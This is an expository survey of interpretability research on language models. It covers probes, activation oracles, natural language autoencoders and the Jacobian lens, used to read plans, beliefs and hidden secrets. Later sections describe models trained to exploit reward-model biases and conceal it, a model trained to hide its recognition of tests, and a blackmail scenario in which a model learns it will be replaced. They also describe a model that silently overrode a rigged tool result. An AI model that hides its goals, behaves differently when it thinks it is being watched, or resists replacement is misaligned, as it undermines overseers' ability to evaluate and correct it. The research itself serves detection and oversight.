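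An agent's mistakes are the best test of a decoder, as the example of the rat and its two decoders showed, but the result here is mixed. About 87% of the agent's moves are optimal on the true grid, slightly more than on the decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. The probe therefore makes many errors that the agent doesn't share.

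Some of the agreement on mistakes could also easily arise by chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would look correct even on an arbitrary map. The decoded maps accounted for 88.4% of mistakes in grids with few walls, but only 37.4% in the most maze-like ones, where usually just one direction is right.

### Decoding the route

Arghal and colleagues also trained small transformers to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. They counted a sequence as correct only if every move was right. Using activations recorded after the reasoning, the best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the same decoder using activations from before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five moves, the best result was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning, compared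 with about 0.1% (0.25<sup>5</sup>) for random guessing.

But random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often run straight. If the agent kept its direction 80% of the time and started in each of the four directions equally often, guessing "right" for all five moves would be correct in about 10% of cases (0.25 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>). The decoder predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't base one prediction on another, but it can still learn to repeat one direction.

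The agent also works out each move afresh, because each prompt shows only the current grid. The decoded sequence therefore can't be a stored plan that the agent later follows. At most, the activations contain a route that the agent has found and will probably find again.

A sufficiently powerful decoder could also read the positions of the agent and the goal and work out the route itself. To test this, Arghal and colleagues compared decoders with one, two and four layers. If the decoders were working out the route, larger ones should do consistently better. On activations from after the reasoning, the two-layer decoder beat the four-layer one, and even the one-layer decoder predicted the next move 50.6% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the activations already contain the next move.

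The evidence is weaker for longer sequences, where the one-layer decoder quickly got worse. The four-layer decoder may also have done badly because 3,000 training runs were too few for it. If so, its failure is weak evidence about whether the network or the decoder found the route. Giving the same decoders the grid itself, or activations from an untrained copy of the network, would test this more directly.

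### What written reasoning changes

The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while the next move became much easier to decode. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode from the activations before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the surroundings towards the next action. The model hasn't necessarily lost the map, since it can still attend to the grid in its prompt.

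Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same shift in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a follow-up with a key and a locked door. They could decode the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it. They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, often hundreds of tokens before the text stated a choice. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that a model's activations contained its decision to use a tool before the written reasoning began.

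When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at the last point they tested, the move the model was forced to give always matched its final move. If the same was true in the earlier study, a decoder that correctly predicted 66.5% of next moves after the reasoning was missing information that the model had.

Neither study found a reliable way to control the agent by editing the activations it had probed. Arghal and colleagues swapped in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts. Doing it at every layer at once did change the move, but at the grid's tokens that is much like showing the model a different grid. Okcu and colleagues pushed activations towards a particular move and got that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random push.

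This agent's written reasoning affects its next move much more than the activations that researchers have tried to edit. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. Even when the model had been at least 95% sure of another move, it switched to its second choice in 62.5% of cases.

### What this implies for the strongest models

Most of these models are small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. Planning improved with size in the Qwen3 models, and both Claude models planned a rhyme that Gemma 2 2B improvised. Today's strongest models probably plan short phrases and rhymes, though the evidence from Claude Opus 4.6 is a single couplet. A model's size doesn't predict where its plan will be, because Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B does.

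Training may matter as much as size. In basic training, the text always supplies the correct next word, so a model that fails to plan for "an" still continues from "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is more useful when a model learns by reinforcement from its own output, because a bad early choice then spoils what follows. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions, but didn't test reinforcement learning separately.

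The tasks limit what we can infer about longer plans. A rhyme comes at a known place and has few candidates, and a grid offers four moves, so researchers knew what to look for and roughly where. A plan for a large programming project has no such fixed form, so failing to find one in a strong model would be weak evidence that the model has none. The horizon curves for coding agents also don't yet separate the effect of foresight from those of persistence and task difficulty.

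## Can internal activity be translated into sentences?

Researchers can train language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions often contain real information, but they also contain many false claims. Even a correct claim may come from the other model's input text or from the describing model's own training, rather than from anything the other model was computing.

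Researchers want such a translator because a probe detects only a property chosen in advance. During training at Anthropic, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language, and nobody had thought to train a probe for whether the model took the user to be Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into sentences. In one such conversation, references to Russian appeared long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Changing the vodka to champagne didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. These results led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

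Nobody can look up the correct translation of an activation, so researchers test translations indirectly. They can plant a fact in a model and check whether the translation mentions it, or try to rebuild the activation from the sentence. They can also change the activation and watch the model's behaviour, or compare the sentence with the result of another method.

### Asking questions about an activation

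In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about the activations of another, the target model. The main difficulty was that no collection of activations with correct descriptions existed, so they produced activations whose content they already knew. Another language model wrote a "control prompt", such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with a question and answer about it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*). The researchers saved the target model's activations as it processed the control prompt, then trained the decoder to answer the question correctly from those activations. On tasks with known answers, such as uncovering a hidden instruction, the decoder did better than probes.

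Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training. Its prompt contains a row of placeholders followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. Early in the oracle's processing, the researchers add one of the target model's activations, *v*, to the oracle's own activation, *h*, at each placeholder:

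*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector *v*. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* without changing *v*'s direction. If *h* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* = (0, 20), the researchers add (0, 5) to *h* and get (3, 9).

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. This prediction task needs no labels and works with any text.

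Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could uncover secrets planted in models through training. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to play the game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, and the activations came from prompts that didn't contain the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. Oracles also beat such methods on two other kinds of secret. On one of the three kinds, though, having the model continue a text that began "The secret is" worked better than reading its activations.

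### Does the translator read the activation or the text?

Suppose the target model is given the text "United States" and we ask a decoder for the country's currency. The decoder is itself a language model, so it only has to recover the country from the target model's internal activity and can supply "dollar" from its own training. Its answer would not show that the target model's activity encodes the currency.

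In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed that this could explain much of the earlier success. On six kinds of fact like this one, a LatentQA decoder reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations averaged 64% accuracy. An ordinary copy of Llama given the text and the question, but no activations, also averaged 64%. The researchers then trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations, and an ordinary copy given the reconstructed text again averaged 64%. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to answer the questions, and the decoder may have relied only on that text.

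In a stricter test, the researchers taught the target model, but not the decoder, facts about invented people. When the facts matched what the people's names suggested, the decoder correctly named a person's country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the answers were invented too, the decoder scored zero on all six questions, although the target model had learned the facts.

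They also reversed the test, so that the decoder contained the facts and the target model didn't. The decoder still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but none of the facts can have come from the target model.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their more broadly trained oracles. The target model read only a person's name, so the oracle could not get the answers from the text. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for the oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. Oracles can therefore read some of what only the target model has learned, but they miss most of it. The target models' own accuracy also depended on the question format. They answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly,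 but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to prevent the shortcut by changing the training questions. A language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle has to answer it from activations recorded during the first part, so recovering the nearby text is not enough. But the oracle may be making the prediction itself rather than reading it from the activations, as any powerful decoder of later events can.

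Oracles also tend to answer even without good grounds, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question could shift an oracle's score by 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

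### An oracle that learned to miss the secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the activations of a model we suspect of hiding something can make the oracle worse at finding the secret. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained separate oracles on the original model and on the models with secrets, using the same questions and answers each time. The table gives the results for models that were trained only on Taboo and gave helpful hints.

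| The oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a model hiding another word | 71% | 86% |
| a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The loss was mostly specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva also made models that hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a moon model did the opposite.

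The information did reach the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the secret word far better than chance even when the oracle didn't name it. The researchers then undid training's changes to parts of the oracle. This restored the word's probability most in layers 18 to 23, so these layers seem to divert the information before it reaches the answer.

A plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in all the activations the oracle trained on, whatever the question. A trace that is always present doesn't help the oracle choose between answers, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

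The study used one small model and five artificial secrets, and the effect was weaker in models trained to refuse requests for the word. But it gives us a reason to distrust an oracle that finds nothing, especially one trained on the suspect model. An oracle trained on an earlier version of the model would be safer, if one exists.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The describer receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *z*. The rebuilder, *R*, receives only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training makes the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation as small as possible:

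loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilder can't restore it, so the describer has a reason to include it.

At first, a copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next words. They trained the describer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the rebuilder to produce the activation from the summary. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the describer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while continuing to train the rebuilder on the new descriptions. They also penalised the describer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

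The usual score is the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.8 and the NLA's loss is 0.2, the score is 75%. Anthropic's NLAs typically began at 30% to 40% after learning from the summaries and ended at 60% to 80%.

The rebuilder seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions rather than on a private code, which the two models could in principle have developed. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

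On five tests with known answers, the descriptions also became more informative with training, although on one test the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the results don't rule out that a translator is only recovering the text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests that come closer. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. The descriptions brought out information that Qwen's activations contained but Qwen couldn't report. But the text also contained this information,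 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer it directly from the text far more accurately.

Subtraction is another way to reduce the influence of the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's. If both models read the same text, much of what the text contributes should cancel out. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

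Editing a description can provide causal evidence that it captures something the model uses. In the rhyming experiment, changing a rabbit to a mouse in the description changed the rhyme, but the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. They took the description of the activation at the end of the formula, replaced "reward" with "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the original activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. The edit didn't name any number, so this is better evidence than the rhyming experiment. But the model's choice of even numbers depended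 on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to work on the publicly available version of Opus 4.6.

In the most realistic test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The model had been trained on fabricated documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without seeing the training data. The researchers hadn't reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools.

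The NLA started as a copy of the altered Haiku, though, so it had the same training on the fabricated documents and may have identified the behaviour from that training. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to uncover the secret, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what Haiku was representing when it added the chocolate.

### What reconstruction doesn't reward

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that successfully reconstructing an activation from a sentence shows only that the sentence identifies the activation, not that the sentence is true. A false description can still identify something. If only one man in a room is wearing a hat, "the man in the red hat" picks him out even if the hat is orange.

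False details are very common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs released by Anthropic. A language model given only the NLAs' descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time, yet 76% to 93% of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's description conveyed that the text was about a person's real name but gave three false names.

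These percentages may overstate the problem for anyone who wants to read predictions. If a model is planning a rhyme it hasn't written yet, a correct description of the plan would also count as unsupported by the text. But invented names are plainly errors.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved.

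The scoring rule may be partly responsible. The researchers scale all activations to length 1. If *m* is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest average error that any rebuilder can achieve is

2 − 2‖*m*‖.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the smallest error is 2. The description "it is horizontal", when true, usefully rules out half the possibilities. But left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the describer gets no reward.

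Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the rebuilder a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the description "it is horizontal" shows that it came from "right" and earns a reward. In their tests, this preserved much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

Near the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly by having a language model check the descriptions' claims. Claims about the text became more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when the researchers applied this reward throughout training. Comparing claims with the text also can't show whether a claim about the model's predictions is true.

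Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring positions. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise evaluates each claim separately rather than treating a whole description as faithful or unfaithful.

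An NLA may also omit the connection between two things it describes correctly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. A classifier could predict the model's answer from the NLA's description almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It could barely predict whether the pressure had changed the answer, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.60 where Sood reports a result. For one kind of pressure, a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the description.

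Sood also added to descriptions a sentence saying whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the rebuilder no more than a false one, so training apparently didn't reward the describer for including this information. Bazzani and Mossing found that training beyond the early stages didn't help with a similar task either. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Sood's probe suggests that activations contain at least some of this information, although the probe's advantage was much smaller for other kinds of pressure.

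### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It aims to find which words a model would become more likely to write, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. The lens returns a ranked list of single tokens instead of sentences, and it uses no separate language model as a translator.

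For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>,

over 1,000 texts, all positions *t* in them, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. The quantity being averaged is a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the final layer responds to a tiny change in each number at layer ℓ. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average table and pass the result to the model's ordinary output stage:

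lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*)).

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *W* turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In a single text, an activation's effect depends on what the model is doing at that moment. Averaging over many texts leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word. Without *J*, the formula becomes the logit lens, the method researchers used on Leela's forgotten puzzles. It works well mainly in late layers. Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to match the model's final output and tends to show the final answer but miss the steps before it.

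The main tests changed those steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. At intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens returned "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured the activation's strength along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two values, changing nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

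Across 50 such questions, this kind of swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same swap should also work in different tasks, so replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, language and continent that the model gives. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

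The lens can also show a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it returned "fight", and Sonnet then wrote a second line ending in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, which is a sign that Sonnet chose it to fit the planned rhyme.

At Anthropic's request, an outside researcher reviewed the paper and considered a simpler explanation for the results on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for French things. Changing the country would then change the answer directly, and the model wouldn't need to identify the country first. Gurnee and colleagues reply that changing the intermediate concept takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than changing the answer, whereas a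 shared direction should have made both changes work at the same depth.

The reviewer found this convincing for the Claude models and reproduced several of the paper's results on Qwen 3.6 27B. But on some of the Qwen prompts, changing the answer worked about as well as changing the intermediate concept, so the simpler explanation may hold in some cases. The reviewer recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, partly because its false positive rate is uncertain.

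A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal activity. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during that task too.

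The lens can also miss information that the model has. When the model continued a text with lines of regular width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked a question that required the count. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, especially in roughly the first third of the layers, where the lens returns mostly noise. The basic lens also has no entry for ideas that take more than one token to write.

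### When different methods agree

Agreement is most convincing when the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. An oracle and an NLA both begin as copies of the target model, so they could produce the same plausible but false account. The Jacobian lens is less likely to share such an error because it is computed from measured effects on the model's output. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens returned "reward" and "bias", which fits the NLA descriptions of the altered Haiku. Researchers knew the right answer in both cases because they had planted it.

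Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a later layer of the altered Haiku, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The choice of layer may explain this, because earlier work on the same kind of model had found the reward-model features only near the middle of the network. A difference between two methods is evidence against either one only if both were applied to the same layer.

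The best confirmation of a description may come from evidence outside the activations. For the Russian answers, the descriptions led to a specific guess about the training data, which the researchers could check by reading the data.

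## What happens when the reading and the report disagree?

When a decoder's reading and a model's own answer disagree, either could be wrong, or both could be right about different things. The clearest evidence comes from settings where researchers can check both against the truth. Sobotka and colleagues did this with language models playing games with hidden information, and found that the readings were usually more accurate than the answers.

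### Guessing what other players are hiding

In one game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B every round and score points. The model sees the payoffs and every past move, but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of playing A. Another game is a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 numbered cards, where the model can't see the other players' cards. In the third, The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue about a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

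The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last token before the model chose its action. Separately, they gave the model the same text followed by a direct question, such as which card another player probably had. They compared the two methods on 800 repeated games, 400 poker hands and 230 games of The Chameleon.

The probes did better than the models' answers on four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the game's Nash equilibrium, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. On the equilibrium, the models' answers were worse than always giving the average from the probe's training data. The models' answers did better on the fifth fact, the secret word in The Chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues didn't train a probe for this word because they thought decoding it would take a much more powerful decoder.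 They instead measured how closely each activation matched the model's own vectors for the candidate words, and the weakness of this method probably explains the result.

The other comparisons weren't quite even either. For the opponent's strategy, the probe learned from about 2,600 games, while the model had to answer a single question immediately. The researchers drew the strategies so that every probability of playing A was equally likely. If the opponent plays A in all of the first three rounds, someone who knows how the strategies were drawn should expect a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%. A probe can learn from its training examples to estimate 80% instead of 100%. But the question asked for the opponent's "most likely policy", and the single most likely value is 100%, so a model could lose points by answering correctly.

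Models also report less accurately when they answer immediately. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, gave much more accurate answers in almost every test. Some of the gap between reading and report therefore comes from how the researchers asked.

### A belief, or just available information?

The researchers trained their probes on the true values, so the probes use whatever in the activations best predicts those values. The model may believe something else, just as the rat in the earlier example could be wrong about the food while one of the decoders was right.

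Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the best linear estimate of the true value from the activations that feed into the action. They state that this definition doesn't assume the model uses the estimate. They also argue that every part of the network that reads the residual stream begins with a linear step, so the rest of the network can easily use whatever a linear probe can recover. That is a good reason to call the information available, but calling it a belief is questionable if the model doesn't act on it.

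Their comparison with raw inputs, described earlier, supports the narrower conclusion that the network must have computed something about the equilibrium. The check gave the same result for which of two types of opponent the model faced. The researchers ran it only on the repeated games and only with Llama.

They also calculated how much the models could have gained by acting on the decoded strategy. In about 95% of 1,000 repeated games, choosing the best action against that strategy had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. This sounds like strong evidence that the models ignored what they knew, but there are three reasons for caution:

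- The researchers compared one definite action with the model's probabilities for both actions. A model that gave the right action a 99% chance would still count as having done worse. The conclusion held when they used only the model's most probable action, but the 95% figure exaggerates how badly the models played.
- The payoffs were random numbers, so in half of the games one action pays more whatever the opponent does (½ × ½ + ½ × ½). Choosing well in those games takes no belief about the opponent.
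- A simple count of past moves estimates the strategy nearly as well as the probe, so acting on the count would have helped too.

The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded strategy would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The models fell short partly because they preferred the letter A, even when the researchers listed B first. They would also have scored higher by acting on their own answers, so they failed to use either their reports or the readings.

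Other results suggest that the decoded information had little influence on play. Pushing activations towards a different strategy moved the models' play in the expected direction in around 70% of repeated games, where 50% is chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed their play much more, though it didn't reliably improve their payoffs. When the two types of opponent differed in their payoffs, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, although the opponent's type was harder to decode than in easier versions of the task. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have worked directly from the moves and payoffs, without first identifying the opponent's type.

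To target the model's own view more directly, the researchers also trained probes to predict what it would answer if asked. These answers were generally easier to decode than the truth. The activations just before an action can therefore contain both an accurate estimate and the less accurate one the model would report.

Stronger models show a smaller gap between what they report and what they do. When GPT-5.4 mini played games with two actions, acting on its own answers would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials, but the figure rose to 28.1% with three actions.

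### Keeping up with new evidence

A reliable belief should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays A 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each move shifts the log odds between the types by

log [Pr(move | second type) / Pr(move | first type)].

Seeing A should therefore multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, whether it happens in round 1 or round 15.

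In the early rounds of the repeated games, Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount, and the probes' readings followed Bayes' rule much better than the models' answers did. Later, the decoded changes became too small. Their correlation with the correct changes fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the repeated games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon.

The probe may be partly responsible, since its output could flatten out when the evidence becomes very strong. But the models' answers, including the closed models', also drifted, so the probe is probably not the only cause. A probe tested only in short games could therefore seem more reliable than it would be in long ones.

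### What a model takes its user to be

The user is often the most important part of a chatbot's environment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation hints at them.

The researchers' best evidence of a decoded belief about users comes from the faulty version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages. In each of the five conversations they looked at, the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it. They hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seems to have treated weak clues as signs of the user's native language. Because the readings matched the model's particular mistake each time, they probably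 reflect its own picture of the user and not just facts in the text.

A report can also give the right answer but mislead readers about where it came from. In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model gave 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces features confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

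### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Whether a conversation is a test is also a fact about the environment. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. Companies usually look for this awareness in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests that the model mentioned without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. Anyone who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

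Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking the model afterwards lets it go back over the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time. Asking also relies on the model to answer honestly.

They therefore looked for awareness in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. They took 50 random tokens from each response, translated the activation at each one into a description, and had another model check whether the description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the response as showing awareness. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed awareness, and on 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, the share was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.

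The 5% threshold is fragile, because with 50 descriptions per response, a false alarm in one description per thousand would be enough to mark almost 5% of responses (1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.049). Some descriptions also only named a well-known benchmark. A model can recognise an exam question without believing it is taking the exam, since people often ask for help with such questions.

The researchers couldn't check the model's true belief, so they tested whether the measurement changed when the belief should have. On six evaluations, pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised the measured awareness, and pushing them the other way lowered it. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several differences were small enough to be noise. This makes the method useful for comparing situations,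 but it doesn't give the probability that the model assigns to being tested.

The method can also miss awareness that the model puts in writing. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The model mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions revealed this suspicion. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of the gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written suspicion didn't mention a test.

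### A model trained to hide what it recognises

To get a label for every prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning, but to keep writing the symbol.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. They built all of these methods on the original Qwen, so none could learn what the symbol meant. None predicted the symbol reliably, and the methods didn't consistently beat chance.

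This result is worrying because the model relied on fairly obvious clues. When a prompt identified it as a member of the invented family, it wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. The model may therefore often write the symbol because a prompt looks like an exam question, rather than because it shows signs of a safety test.

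The symbol is also a kind of report, and it can be wrong. When the prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the model wrote the symbol on 94.3% of HarmBench requests but on only 0.4% of a set of simulated scenarios for agents. If the model believed the prompt in both cases, it almost always omitted the symbol in the agent scenarios despite that belief, and a decoder that correctly detected the belief there would be scored as wrong. The failure of these methods is still good evidence that they can't yet be relied on to detect unspoken awareness, but it doesn't show how much is due to the decoders and how much to the labels. The study also didn't test natural language autoencoders.

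### Can a model report its own internal states?

In most conversations, nobody can tell whether a model's description of its internal state is accurate or just plausible. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created cases where the correct answer was known by adding the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

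According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026), Claude Opus detected the injected word about one time in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also reports that some models could use a memory of their earlier intentions to distinguish their own words from words someone else had inserted into their answers. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

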